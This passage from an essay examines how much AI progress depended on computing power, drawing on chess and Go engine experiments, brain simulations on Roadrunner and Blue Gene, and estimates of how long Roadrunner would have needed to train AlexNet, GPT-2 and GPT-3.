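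He also expected 10^20 before 2030, which looks much less likely by the same measure. The top-ranked system in June 2026, China's LineShine, reached 2.2 × 10^18 (TOP500, 2026), only about twice Frontier's speed four years earlier. But this ranking measures high-precision arithmetic and includes only machines whose owners submit results. Neural networks can use less precise numbers. Nvidia's H100 chips each perform about 10^15 low-precision operations per second, so 100,000 of them would reach 10^20, and AI companies have built clusters of that size.

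Legg thought 2025 was the most likely year for human-level AI. His average estimate was 2028, because he gave some probability to the 2030s, and he was 90% confident it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes on the future of AI, asked in the comments how Legg could be so confident when people with similar knowledge disagreed. Legg replied that few people followed both neuroscience and the growth of computing power, and that those he had asked gave similar estimates. He admitted that this was probably a biased sample.

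When 2025 came, Legg did not say that AGI had arrived. In The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. To qualify, a system has to pass a broad set of such tasks, and then teams of people with full access to it have to search for months without finding a weakness. AI systems in December 2026 outperform experts at some work but still fail at some ordinary work, so they don't clearly pass. Legg's average estimate of 2028 and his wider range could still prove right, and he predicted in 2009 that sceptics would deny AGI had arrived even when it had.

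He was less accurate about how it would happen. He thought deep belief networks and several related methods would lead within ten years to models able to do the job of the brain's cortex. Powerful models that generate text and images appeared at about that time, but they mostly used methods that weren't on his list. This fits his general argument quite well, since he thought researchers would still have to search for the algorithm.

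### The bitter lesson and Brooks's reply

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a program through rewards), made the historical case in a much-quoted short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that over seventy years of AI research, general methods able to use more computation eventually outperformed other methods by a large margin.

He gives four examples. In chess, the program that beat Kasparov relied on massive search through possible moves, which dismayed researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later, when programs combined search with learning from self-play. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, entrants that built in knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did far more computation. Deep learning later used even more computation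 and less built-in knowledge. In vision, researchers began by writing programs to look for edges and simple shapes, and later moved to neural networks that learn nearly everything from images.

Sutton's explanation is that researchers work as though their computing power were fixed. It nearly is over a single project, so the obvious way to improve results is to add human knowledge, which works for a while. But much more computation soon becomes available, and programs full of hand-built knowledge are hard to adapt to it. He concludes that researchers should build in only the methods for making discoveries, not what people have already discovered about space, objects or other minds. Search and learning are the two methods that seem to keep improving with more computation.

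Search and learning are ideas too, though, and Sutton leaves out projects that had plenty of speed and failed. Włodzisław Duch, another commentator on Moravec's essay, mentioned the Fifth Generation project, which had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would do. He said "not much came out" of it. Sutton could fairly answer that fast logic isn't the same as learning. But that would mean computing power helps only certain methods, and it's much easier to tell which ones afterwards.

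The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days. In *A Better Lesson*, he argued that people were still contributing ingenuity, but in different places. The networks that recognise images are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filter at every position in a picture. Designers built this in because an object is the same wherever it appears, and a network would need many times more computation to learn this for itself. People also design the rest of the network, choose how to train it and label the training images.

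Brooks thought vision networks needed more built-in knowledge. One network had mistaken a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. No person would do that, because people know that stop signs are red and can recognise red under different lighting.

He added that the computation was getting too expensive. Moore's Law was slowing down, and many networks were so expensive to train that only very large companies could afford it. A self-driving car's computers needed about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 watts for a human brain. He wanted researchers to count the total cost of a solution, including the human work.

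Brooks was right that the human contribution never disappeared, though some of his examples are now weaker. In 2020 Google researchers trained transformers to recognise images with very little built-in knowledge of this kind, and given enough training images they matched the best convolutional networks. Brooks was also right that progress in chips was slowing, which mattered because Sutton had based his argument on computation getting steadily cheaper. Training runs kept growing anyway, because companies spent more and bought chips designed for neural networks. This made Brooks's complaint about cost more accurate, but the results kept improving as Sutton expected.

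### The hardware lottery

Sutton and Moravec mostly treat computing power as a single quantity, but it also matters what kind of work a machine does well. Moravec learned this in 1992, during a sabbatical at the company that made the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of small processors linked in a grid. He tried half a dozen ways of fitting his robot program onto one with 4,096 processors, but the processors communicated so slowly that he never got more than about 40 MIPS, twice the speed of his desktop computer.

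*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that this kind of mismatch has often decided which ideas succeed. An idea wins the lottery when it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Hooker's main example is neural networks. Researchers invented backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how each parameter should change during training, by the 1960s and later reinvented it twice. They had combined it with convolutional networks by 1989, but most of the field took about two more decades to accept that deep networks were promising.

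Hooker attributes the delay largely to ordinary processors, which handle complicated sequences of instructions well but have to move data to and from memory through a narrow channel. Multiplying large tables of numbers fills this channel quickly. GPUs avoided much of the problem, but their makers had designed them for video games, so neural networks benefited by accident. She notes that a 2012 Google project used 16,000 processor cores to learn to recognise cats, and that a project a year later did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

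Software can have the same effect. Until the mid-1990s most AI students learned LISP or Prolog, which suit logical rules but make neural networks awkward to write. If Hooker is right, the veterans who judged neural networks a failure did so partly because of the languages they used.

Hooker's argument supports the view that ideas can't succeed until the right machines exist, but it is a problem for the view that any increase in computing power is enough. It also weakens Sutton's evidence, because the methods that won may have done so by suiting the available chips, while better methods lost because nobody could run them fast enough. Capsule networks, a design meant to help computers recognise objects from different angles, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs. Nobody knows whether they would have done better on suitable hardware, and Hooker admits that such questions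 are hard to answer.

She was more doubtful about simply building larger networks, which she compared to building a ladder to the moon. One image network had nearly twice the parameters of its predecessor but was only about one percentage point more accurate. That example hasn't been a good guide to language models, which kept improving as developers made them larger.

Researchers have some influence over the lottery. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) advises them to write algorithms for chips that aren't widely available yet, which gives manufacturers a reason to build them. But by Hooker's figures, a new chip cost $30–80 million and took two to three years to develop, so manufacturers prefer to build for methods that already have customers. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about text diffusion, which produces a passage by refining all of it over several steps instead of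 writing one word after another. Current chips are better suited to transformers, so researchers may neglect diffusion even if it would be better in the long run.

### Why nothing happened when supercomputers caught up

If computing power sets the pace of AI, something should perhaps have happened when the fastest computers caught up with the brain. They caught up before 2008, the date often given by people who raise this objection. IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second by October 2005, as Bostrom noted in a postscript to his 1998 paper. This was already more than twice Moravec's figure for the brain, and Roadrunner's speed was about ten times that figure. In another postscript, dated March 2008, Bostrom wrote that no major breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred.

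Moravec's defenders reply that AI requires enough computing power, but that computing power alone doesn't produce it. In 1998 he predicted that supercomputers would reach this speed within about a decade and that their owners would use them for things other than AI, which is what happened.

His figure was also low, because it assumed very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of a thousand neurons do without simulating each neuron. People who don't yet know how to write such programs need faster computers. Bostrom's upper estimate, which counts every signal between neurons, was 10^17.

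The figure was also only for running a mind, not training one. Moravec expected factories to train robots on machines perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as each robot's own computer. This was only his rough guess, but it implies that training a robot with a human-level brain would take a machine capable of 10^17 operations per second, about 100 times as fast as Roadrunner.

This reply can be used to excuse any failure, because if hardware is only a precondition, someone can always say that researchers haven't had time to find the ideas. It also sounds close to McCarthy's view, since both sides now agree that AI needs ideas as well as machines, but they still disagree about where the ideas come from. Moravec thought researchers would find them by trial and error on fast machines, so most should appear after those machines become affordable, whereas McCarthy saw no need to wait for the machines.

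Moravec's version depends on when ordinary researchers got fast machines, and a supercomputer at a weapons laboratory is weak evidence of that. Bostrom had allowed up to ten years between the first sufficiently fast supercomputer and one that AI researchers could use. Counting from Blue Gene/L, that period would end in 2015. In 2009, Legg's PC with two graphics cards reached a tenth of Moravec's figure. Neural networks took off in 2012, on roughly similar machines.

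## Which AI applications improved with faster machines

The 2008 impression that few applications were held back by slow machines can be tested for some applications of the time, because people recorded how well the programs performed and what hardware they ran on. Chess has the longest record.

### Chess

A chess program lists every legal move, then every reply to each move, and so on, building a tree of positions. When it reaches its depth limit, it scores the positions there by adding up the pieces (a pawn counts as 1, a knight or bishop as about 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as about 9) and adjusting for things like the safety of the king. It then works backwards through the tree, assuming that each side will choose its best move.

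The game tree grows very quickly as a program looks further ahead. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives the example of a game with ten possible moves each turn, where looking four moves ahead takes 10,000 evaluations and looking six moves ahead takes a million. A typical chess position has 30 to 40 legal moves.

Programs skip most of this work with a method called alpha-beta pruning. Suppose a program has found a move worth 3 points. While examining a second move, it finds a reply that limits that move to 2 points. It can drop the second move without looking at the other replies, because the move is already worse than the first. According to Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, pruning cuts the effective number of branches at each step to about six. A program that relies on pruning alone therefore needs a machine about six times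 as fast to look one move further ahead.

Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A player rated 200 points above an opponent scores about 76% on average. Grandmasters have ratings of at least 2500, and Garry Kasparov's peak was 2851.

In the late 1970s Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle, made copies of it play each other at different search depths. Each extra move of depth was worth about 200 rating points, but the gains shrank beyond a depth of about seven. Searching one move deeper takes about six times the speed, or 2.6 doublings, so each doubling was worth nearly 80 points. The team behind Deep Blue expected 200 points from a tenfold speedup, or 60 per doubling. A program with a 60-point advantage scores only about 59% against its slower copy, but computers kept doubling in speed for decades.

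Researchers disagreed about how strong deeper search could make chess programs. In 1990 Hans Berliner and colleagues concluded from such experiments that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. Feng-hsiung Hsu and colleagues projected that their own machine would reach a rating of 3400 if it could search 14 or 15 moves deep. At IBM, Hsu helped develop that machine into Deep Blue, which lost to Kasparov in 1996 and beat him 3½ to 2½ in 1997. Regan places its strength between the two projections.

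Deep Blue had 480 special chess chips. Each could examine at least 2 million positions per second, so together they could in theory examine about a billion. They averaged 200 million, partly because alpha-beta search is hard to divide among processors. The results for earlier moves determine which later moves can be skipped, and another processor may still be examining those earlier moves.

Deep Blue also contained a lot of hand-built knowledge. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) describes the speed of the chips as secondary, though still important. Hsu could have made them much faster, but thought this too risky in the time left before the match. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) credit the victory to the chips, the parallel design, a complex scoring function, a database of grandmaster games and a strong emphasis on searching some lines of play more deeply than others. McCarthy's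 complaint that chess programs substituted computation for understanding was therefore only partly fair to Deep Blue.

### Old programs on new machines, and the reverse

Faster machines and better programs arrived together, so the historical record alone can't separate their effects. A more direct method is to run a new program at the speed of an old machine, or an old program on a new machine.

*Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) limited how many positions Stockfish 8, a strong chess program from 2016, could search. Stockfish still played at Kasparov's level when slowed to about 68 MIPS, the speed of a good desktop PC from 1994. Moravec's figure for Deep Blue, 3 million MIPS, is more than 40,000 times as high. Hippke estimated that Stockfish needed at most 100 to 1,000 times less computing power than the best PC programs of each period, which used far less than Deep Blue. The advantage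 shrank on very slow machines, where no program can do much. Hippke simulated the old speeds but left Stockfish with a modern amount of memory, so a real 1994 PC might have done somewhat worse.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed running the comparison in both directions in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021). In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke first tried Rebel 6, from a series of programs that had been among the world's strongest. On a modern machine, it lost all 1,000 games to a recent version of Stockfish. This showed that Stockfish was far better, but it's impossible to calculate a rating gap when one program loses every game.

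Hippke then compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Processors costing under $1,000 became about eight times as fast over that period, but the old version needed 32 times as much computation to match the new one. That is three doublings from faster hardware and five from better software. Hippke estimated from ratings that computing power explained 30–50% of the improvement. The games lasted about 30 seconds or less, so the split might differ for slower chess.

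*Komodo 8* (Silver, 2014) describes a test prompted by two strong players who claimed that chess programs had improved only because of faster computers. Silver ran Komodo 8, then a new program, on a smartphone against Deep Shredder 10, a top program from 2006, on a desktop PC about 50 times as fast. At 60 points per doubling, the PC's advantage was worth more than 300 points, but Komodo won four games and drew two. Six games is a very small sample, and Silver was writing for ChessBase, which sells Komodo, but the result agrees with Hippke's much larger tests.

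These experiments measure the computer speed needed to run a program, but not the speed needed to develop it. Regan notes that programmers now set the weights in the scoring function through massive testing. A 1994 PC could have run something like Stockfish, but a programmer in 1994 would have had great difficulty tuning it on the machines available. So some of the improvement attributed to better programs in these experiments also depended on faster computers.

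By 2008 chess programs had little need for faster machines to beat top human players. Deep Fritz, a commercial program, had beaten the world champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2 in 2006, and in 2009 a program on a pocket device scored 9½ out of 10 in a tournament against human players.

### Go

The methods that worked for chess worked poorly for Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 board, trying to surround territory and each other's stones. After one move by each player, there are 400 possible positions in chess and about 130,000 in Go. If a typical Go position has around 250 reasonable moves, even ideal pruning leaves about 16 branches at each step, so a machine must be about 16 times as fast to look one move further in the same time.

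Scoring the positions was an even bigger problem. A chess program can roughly estimate who is ahead by counting pieces. In Go every stone is the same, and whether a group of stones will survive may depend on moves much later in the game. Nobody knew how to write a quick and reliable scoring rule, and without one, a program that searches deeper only misjudges more positions. The best programs relied on hand-written patterns and rules. Some could not use extra time at all, so a faster computer only made them choose the same move sooner.

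In 2006 programmers began to use a method called Monte Carlo tree search, which avoids the need for a scoring rule. It works roughly like this:

1. The program picks a possible move and plays the rest of the game very quickly, choosing moves largely at random for both sides.
2. At the end of the game it counts who won, which is easy in a finished game.
3. It repeats this many thousands of times and records how often each move led to a win.
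4. It spends more of its remaining games on the moves and replies that have done well so far, so the tree grows deepest where the play is strongest.

A single random game gives almost no information about a move. But if Black wins 600 of 1,000 random games after one move and 450 of 1,000 after another, the first move is probably better. The typical error in a win rate from 1,000 random games is about 1.6 percentage points, and playing four times as many games halves it. A faster machine can therefore estimate win rates more accurately as well as search deeper.

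The new method soon brought programs to the level of an advanced amateur on a small 9 × 9 board. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, reports a 2008 experiment in which researchers repeatedly doubled the number of random games that two programs, MoGo and the weaker FatMan, played per move. Each doubling added roughly 100 Elo points, though the gains gradually shrank. In the middle of the range, a program had about a 65% chance of beating a copy of itself with half the computing power. MoGo needed only 64 random games per move to play as well as FatMan did with 1,024, so its better method was equivalent to a speedup of about 16 times.

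In 2008 MoGo also ran on a supercomputer. That August, the month of the blog thread, it beat a professional player who had given it a nine-stone head start. It was still far weaker than the best humans, but Go was now an application that could make good use of one of the world's largest computers.

### Speech, translation and film ratings

Data was the most obvious limit in speech recognition. Grace describes two studies of programs that transcribed news broadcasts, in which the error rate fell by about the same amount each time the researchers multiplied the training recordings. In 2003, the speech researcher Roger Moore extrapolated such trends and found that they would reach zero errors with between 600,000 and 10 million hours of recordings. Listening to 600,000 hours without a break would take a person 68 years.

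The lines could not be expected to continue to zero, but the enormous figures still suggest that the methods were learning inefficiently. By 2012 Moore thought that error rates for ordinary conversation were levelling off at 20–50%. Faster machines made it practical to train on more recordings, but speed alone would not have removed this plateau.

Machine translation had a similar problem. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose email Grace quotes, thought most language tasks followed the same course: an almost trivial method does fairly well, moderate effort improves on it, and huge quantities of text and statistical tuning add a little more. After that, progress becomes very slow. Davis recalled a researcher whose translation program scored about 0.37 on BLEU, compared with about 0.35 for the competition. BLEU measures how closely a program's output matches human translations. Davis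 was not impressed, but an expert colleague said a gain of that size was really hard. Translation programs needed a lot of computation to extract patterns from large collections of translated text, but the methods were reaching their limits.

Davis's most striking example is FRUMP, a program one graduate student wrote in the 1970s to extract facts from news stories. It got about 40% of them right. About 35 years later the best systems got about 65%, although by Hall's rule of thumb computers had become several hundred million times as fast for their price. Davis warned that the two scores came from different tests and weren't really comparable. Even so, it is hard to argue that slow machines were the main obstacle.

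The Netflix Prize gave every team the same data, about 100 million ratings. The winning team reduced the prediction error by 10.06% in 2009 by blending the predictions of hundreds of models. Fast machines made it easier to train so many models, but the main limits on accuracy were the methods and the randomness of the ratings themselves. Someone who gives a film three stars today might give it four next week, and no program can predict that from past ratings. The contest also suggests an answer to Yudkowsky's question about Aron's graphics cards. A speedup of 100 times could not have contributed much, since thousands of teams took nearly three years to reduce the error by a tenth.

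### Steady gains from exponential growth

Grace's study covered six areas: logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems, board games, factoring, physics simulations, planning and scheduling problems, and machine learning. Where possible, she subtracted an estimate of faster hardware's contribution from the total improvement. She concluded that gains from better algorithms had been roughly 50–100% as large as gains from hardware, so hardware supplied roughly half to two-thirds of the total.

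Chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades. Grace attributed around half of this gain to hardware, though her estimates varied a lot. Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades, and she again attributed about half to hardware. But her evidence on how Go programs respond to speed comes from Monte Carlo programs, so it can't support that estimate for the years before 2006.

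In competitions on fixed hardware, programs for logic puzzles improved by only 5–15% a year. Some planning programs doubled in speed every year through better algorithms alone. Grace warns that people often draw attention to problems like these because progress on them was fast. Accuracy in machine learning was improving more and more slowly, apart from some recent progress in computer vision. AI Impacts, a research project that republished her findings, notes that they stop in 2013 and that progress in machine learning had visibly sped up by 2017.

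Thompson and colleagues chose five applications and collected records of performance and computing power, going back to the 1950s for chess and weather forecasting. They calculated how much performance improved, on average, each time computing power rose tenfold, and how closely the two were related.

| Application | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation explained by computing power | Data points |
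|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
| Temperature forecasts, 3–7 days ahead | Error smaller by about a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 73–94% | 18–22 per forecast |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | Success rate higher by 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

The last two results are shaky. For protein folding, the researchers reviewed about 200 papers and found usable computing figures for only five programs. They meant to study four oil companies but had to leave out three because of sparse or implausible data. They also adjusted the BP figure to account for oil getting harder to find as companies use up the easier sites.

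The pattern in all five is that performance rises with the logarithm of computing power:

performance = a + b × log₁₀(computing power)

Here a is a starting level and b is the gain from a tenfold increase. Going from 1 machine to 10 adds b, and so does going from 10 to 100, even though the first step takes 9 extra machines and the second takes 90. In chess, going from one machine to two adds about 73 points, but going from ten to eleven adds only 10. Progress therefore slows if computing power grows by a fixed amount each year, and steady progress requires it to grow by a fixed percentage.

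Chess programs used about 38% more computing power each year. According to the formula, that increase should add 34 Elo points a year, close to the 38 points the programs actually gained.

The reason for this pattern is clearest in chess and weather forecasting. Each extra move that a chess program looks ahead multiplies the number of positions in its search. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes, and halving the size of the boxes in all three dimensions produces eight times as many to calculate. Such applications improved steadily because Moore's Law made computing power cheaper every year and users also spent more on it.

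The percentages in the table probably overstate how much of the improvement came from computing power. Programs also improved over time, so a calculation that includes only computing power will attribute some of the programmers' work to it. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their figure for computing power includes "the algorithm changes needed to harness it". This may be why they get 88% for chess when Hippke's direct comparison gives half or less, though the periods also differ.

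The case that faster machines caused the improvement draws on engineering tests. US government forecasters, for example, can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours and see whether the forecast improves before they ask for a faster computer. Such tests are good evidence that speed helps, but they don't show how much of the past improvement came from speed.

### Were few applications waiting?

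By 2008, chess programs had overtaken the best players, so the claim that few applications needed more computing power was roughly right for chess. It would have been wrong for most of the previous forty years.

The 2008 argument was wrong about Go. Go programs had been improving with every doubling of computer speed for about two years, and they were still much weaker than professionals.

The 2008 argument was right that faster machines would have done little for speech recognition and translation if researchers had kept the same recordings, texts and methods. But researchers did need more speed to learn from larger collections of data. The argument was closest to the truth for film recommendations, where everyone had the same ratings and even large speedups brought small gains.

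Many of the users who most wanted faster machines worked outside AI. Weather forecasters hoped for models with grid boxes one kilometre wide, which would need about 2,000 times the computing power they had, and oil companies bought some of the largest computers in the world. This may help explain why people in AI thought demand was weak.

But weak demand in 2008 was poor evidence about the future, because researchers could judge how a faster machine would help their existing programs but couldn't predict what new programs they would write for it. In 2005, a survey of AI applications would have listed Go among those that gained little from faster machines, and one new method changed that within a year or two.

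## What the fastest supercomputer of 2008 could have done for AI

One way to check how much computing speed later AI systems needed is to calculate which of them Roadrunner, the fastest supercomputer of 2008, could have trained. Roadrunner is a good choice because its owners also tried to simulate a brain on it and expected a lot from the attempt.

### The machine and its job

The National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency in charge of nuclear weapons, ordered Roadrunner from IBM in 2006 for around $130 million, according to *IBM Computer Achieves Petaflop Performance* (Jackson and Jackson, 2008). *End of the line for Roadrunner supercomputer* (Bryan, 2013) puts the cost at $121 million.

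The United States had stopped testing nuclear weapons underground, and most of its weapons were 30 to 40 years old. To certify that they still worked, the agency needed detailed simulations of the first fraction of a second of an explosion. Irving Wladawsky-Berger, who had run IBM's first parallel supercomputing business, repeated a claim from the company's press release that a physics calculation Roadrunner finished in a week would have taken the fastest machine of 1998 twenty years.

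IBM built Roadrunner from ordinary AMD processors, like those in a good personal computer, and 12,240 Cell chips, a variant of the processor in Sony's PlayStation 3. The AMD processors managed the programs, and the Cells did most of the arithmetic. Each of the machine's 3,060 nodes, in effect separate computers, had four Cells and two AMD processors. Roadrunner therefore got most of its speed from technology developed for video games, as did the graphics cards Aron was using at home.

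The official speed of 1.026 petaflop/s comes from Linpack, a test in which the machine solves an enormous set of linear equations. Slides from Los Alamos National Laboratory give a theoretical peak of 1.38 petaflop/s, so the machine reached about three-quarters of its peak on the test. Linpack is unusually easy to divide among processors, and most programs reach a much smaller fraction of the peak.

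### A billion simulated neurons

In June 2008, while engineers were still checking Roadrunner, Los Alamos researchers used it to run PetaVision, a program that simulated over a billion neurons of the human visual system, with trillions of connections. PetaVision reached 1.144 petaflop/s, faster than Roadrunner's speed on the Linpack benchmark, partly because it used less precise numbers. The laboratory's announcement, *Roadrunner supercomputer puts research at a new scale* (2008), said this opened the way to "human-like cognitive performance in electronic computers". It suggested cameras that could recognise danger, and an autopilot that could take over from an incapacitated driver in dense city traffic.

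Fishbine's *PetaVision*, the laboratory's longer account of the project, explains the reasoning behind these hopes. The human visual cortex has about 10 billion neurons, each of which connects to about 10,000 others and fires about 10 times a second. Counting one operation for each signal gives 10^10 × 10^4 × 10, or 10^15 operations per second, almost exactly Roadrunner's speed. The announcement went further and called human cognition as a whole a petaflop problem, because the brain has about a quadrillion synapses (the connections between neurons). But that allows each synapse only one operation per second. At Fishbine's rate of ten, the whole brain would need ten Roadrunners.

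PetaVision did something quite modest with its petaflop. It simulated only V1, the first of the visual cortex's four main areas. Its neurons detected edges, and when two nearby neurons detected edges at similar angles, each made the other more active, so that smooth curves stood out from the background. This let the program find the border of a circle. The team had set the connection strengths in advance, using experimental results, so the program had not learned to do this.

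The team also had a program called PetANNet, which imitated all four areas and could name objects. It was a feed-forward network, meaning that signals went almost entirely from the image towards the answer. The MIT program it was based on was the most accurate available, and it misidentified objects about 10% of the time. On a workstation, PetANNet took 38 seconds to process a small black-and-white picture. A version scaled up to human size would have taken about a day for each large colour picture, hardly better than the two days McCarthy had calculated for a PDP-10 in 1976.

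Supporters of neural networks had claimed since the 1950s that much larger networks would work much better. "With Roadrunner, we can actually test this hypothesis for the first time," said Luis Bettencourt, who led the project. His team doubted that size alone would be enough. People who see a picture for less than about 50 milliseconds name objects about as accurately as the program did, and with more time they become nearly perfect. The extra time lets signals travel sideways and backwards through the cortex, so the team suspected that the program needed sideways and backward connections. Fishbine adds that a larger network would have to learn from as large and varied a collection of pictures as possible.

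*The Mind's Eye* (June 2012), an article in the laboratory's magazine, *1663*, reported that the team's vision model now had as much processing power as the human visual cortex but was slower and less accurate than a person. Amy Guthormsen, a psychologist on the team, gave the model "a B+ at best". The researchers were combining different kinds of brain scan to find out how the areas of the cortex communicate.

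A few months later AlexNet, a feed-forward network trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs, won the field's main image recognition contest by a wide margin. The MIT laboratory of James DiCarlo, a former member of the PetaVision team, later found that networks of this type had matched the primate brain at recognising objects at a glance. These networks still had no backward connections, as R&D World noted in its report on the work. Bettencourt's hypothesis had proved more accurate than his team's doubts about it, as long as the larger network also had enough pictures to learn from.

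### IBM's rat and cat

IBM researchers led by Dharmendra Modha ran increasingly large brain simulations on Blue Gene supercomputers. Modha (2007), in *Supercomputing 2007*, describes a "rat-scale" model with 55 million neurons and 442 billion synapses. When its neurons fired once a second on average, simulating one second of activity took nine seconds. Two years later the team reached "cat scale" on Dawn, a new Blue Gene at Lawrence Livermore. Modha (2009), in *Archives for 2009*, gives 1.6 billion neurons and 8.6 trillion synapses for the largest run. Simulations at this scale mostly ran 100 to 1,000 times slower than a real brain.

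The size of these models depended mainly on the available memory. The rat-scale model used 8 terabytes, and Dawn had 144. Both work out to about 17 or 18 bytes per synapse, so a machine with eighteen times the memory could hold a model about twenty times as large.

"Cat-scale" meant only that the model had at least as many neurons and synapses as a cat's cortex. The team connected them according to statistics from real brains rather than copying a particular animal's wiring. Henry Markram, who ran a rival project in Switzerland, called the claim a hoax. In The Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as 'Hoax' by Rival Scientist* (2009), he complained that IBM had reduced each neuron to a single point with a very simple equation, leaving out its branches and nearly all of its chemistry.

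Modha had not claimed that the model behaved like a cat. He wrote that the rat-scale simulation "does not sniff cheese" and that the cat-scale one didn't chase the rat. The team showed the model an IBM logo and watched the activity spread from layer to layer, but Modha warned that the model was not learning the logo. IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) defended the work as computer science because it was difficult to spread such a large program evenly over 147,000 processors. The team won a supercomputing prize for this kind of achievement.

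Markram's objection also applied to his own project, because nobody knew which details of a neuron a simulation could safely leave out. Nobody had yet simulated even a fruit fly reacting to sugar water. The neuroscientist Jim Olds told IEEE Spectrum that the field needed an Einstein to supply a basic theory. McCarthy had made a similar remark about AI, joking that it needed three Einsteins.

Without such a theory, researchers also couldn't say how fast a computer would have to be. Modha's team had simulated about 4.5% of a human cortex at 1/83 of real speed on a machine of 0.5 petaflop/s. Scaling up to a whole cortex in real time gives 0.5 ÷ 0.045 × 83, or about 920 petaflop/s, so the team expected to need an exaflop machine and thought one might exist by 2019. Fishbine's method gives about 10 petaflop/s for the whole brain, roughly a hundredth as much, because it allows 10 operations per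 second for each synapse, while IBM's figures imply nearly 5,000. Either estimate could have been far too high or far too low for producing intelligence.

Modha told the *Financial Times* (2008) that it could take ten years for this kind of computing to appear in products. His team spent about two years on brain research and Blue Gene simulations, which led to its first prototype chips in 2010 (EDACafe, 2019). A later chip, TrueNorth, had a million neurons and 256 million synapses. In 2009 the team had talked about chips with 10 billion synapses, about 40 times as many.

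Modha (2019), in *IEEE Computer Cover Feature — TrueNorth*, calls the chip an inference engine, meaning that it runs networks that have already been trained. So ten years of brain simulation had produced an unusual and efficient way to run neural networks, but not a new way to make them intelligent. In 2023 The Next Platform wrote that IBM had still not widely commercialised TrueNorth or its successor. In his 2026 retrospective, *The Long Arc*, Modha puts the group's government funding since 2008 at more than $225 million, nearly twice the price of Roadrunner.

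PetaVision became a free set of tools for building simulated neural networks. *PetaVision Neural Simulation Toolbox on Intel KNLs*, by Yoon, Schultz and Kenyon, describes using it in 2017 on Trinity, a newer Los Alamos supercomputer, to predict the eighth frame of a video from the previous seven. By then, other groups' networks, which owed little to either project, were recognising objects, translating languages and beating the best Go players.

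### What Roadrunner could have trained

Suppose someone had travelled back to June 2008 with the code and data for AlexNet, GPT-2 and its larger successor, GPT-3. How long would Roadrunner have needed to train each?

The answer requires an estimate of each system's training compute. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide by a research group that tracks trends in AI, explains how to count the operations. For a network like AlexNet the formula comes to:

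training compute = 2 × 3 × (connections used per example) × (examples) × (passes through the data)

As with GPT-3, each connection takes two operations, and training triples the total. AlexNet used about 720 million connections per image, and its developers trained it on 1.2 million images, going through the full set about 90 times. Multiplying these numbers gives 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP.

GPT-3's total of about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP is consistent with Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models*, a database of models above 10^23 FLOP. The database describes that threshold as roughly the scale of GPT-3. The usual figure for GPT-2, about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, is less certain because OpenAI did not publish the number of passes through the training data.

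Dividing by Roadrunner's measured speed gives the training times. Most programs run well below a machine's Linpack speed, so the last column repeats the calculation at a tenth of that speed.

| System | Training compute | Time at 1.026 petaflop/s | Time at a tenth of that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP | 8 minutes | 76 minutes |
| GPT-2 (2019) | 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP | 17 days | 5½ months |
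| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 9.6 years | 96 years |

These estimates are rough. Epoch AI considers even the most reliable entries in its main database accurate only to within a factor of three, and OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an earlier set of similar calculations, aimed for a factor of two or three. Errors of that size don't change much here. If the AlexNet figure is three times too low, the slower run takes about four hours. If the GPT-3 figure is three times too high, the faster run still takes over three years, and Roadrunner was in service for only about five.

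In June 2008, PetaVision reached a speed at which it performed as many operations in seven minutes as AlexNet's entire training required. More than four years before AlexNet won its contest, Los Alamos had already run a simulated neural network at the speed and scale that training AlexNet required.

Money would not have been an obstacle to training AlexNet either. Spread over five years, Roadrunner's purchase price comes to about $66,000 a day, before electricity and staff. Training AlexNet would have cost about $350 for eight minutes at full speed, or about $3,500 for 76 minutes at a tenth of that speed. GPT-2 would have cost $1.1 million at full speed and $11 million at a tenth of it. GPT-3 would have cost about $230 million at full speed, nearly twice Roadrunner's purchase price.

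Roadrunner would have needed more than 300 years to train a model that used 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI has since identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least that much computation.

### What the sum leaves out

The official speed is for arithmetic with about 16 significant digits, which physicists need but neural networks don't. With about seven digits, which was enough for AlexNet, a Cell chip can do roughly twice as many operations per second, which could at best halve the times in the table. Chips designed for AI gain much more by using even shorter numbers, but the Cell wasn't designed to do this.

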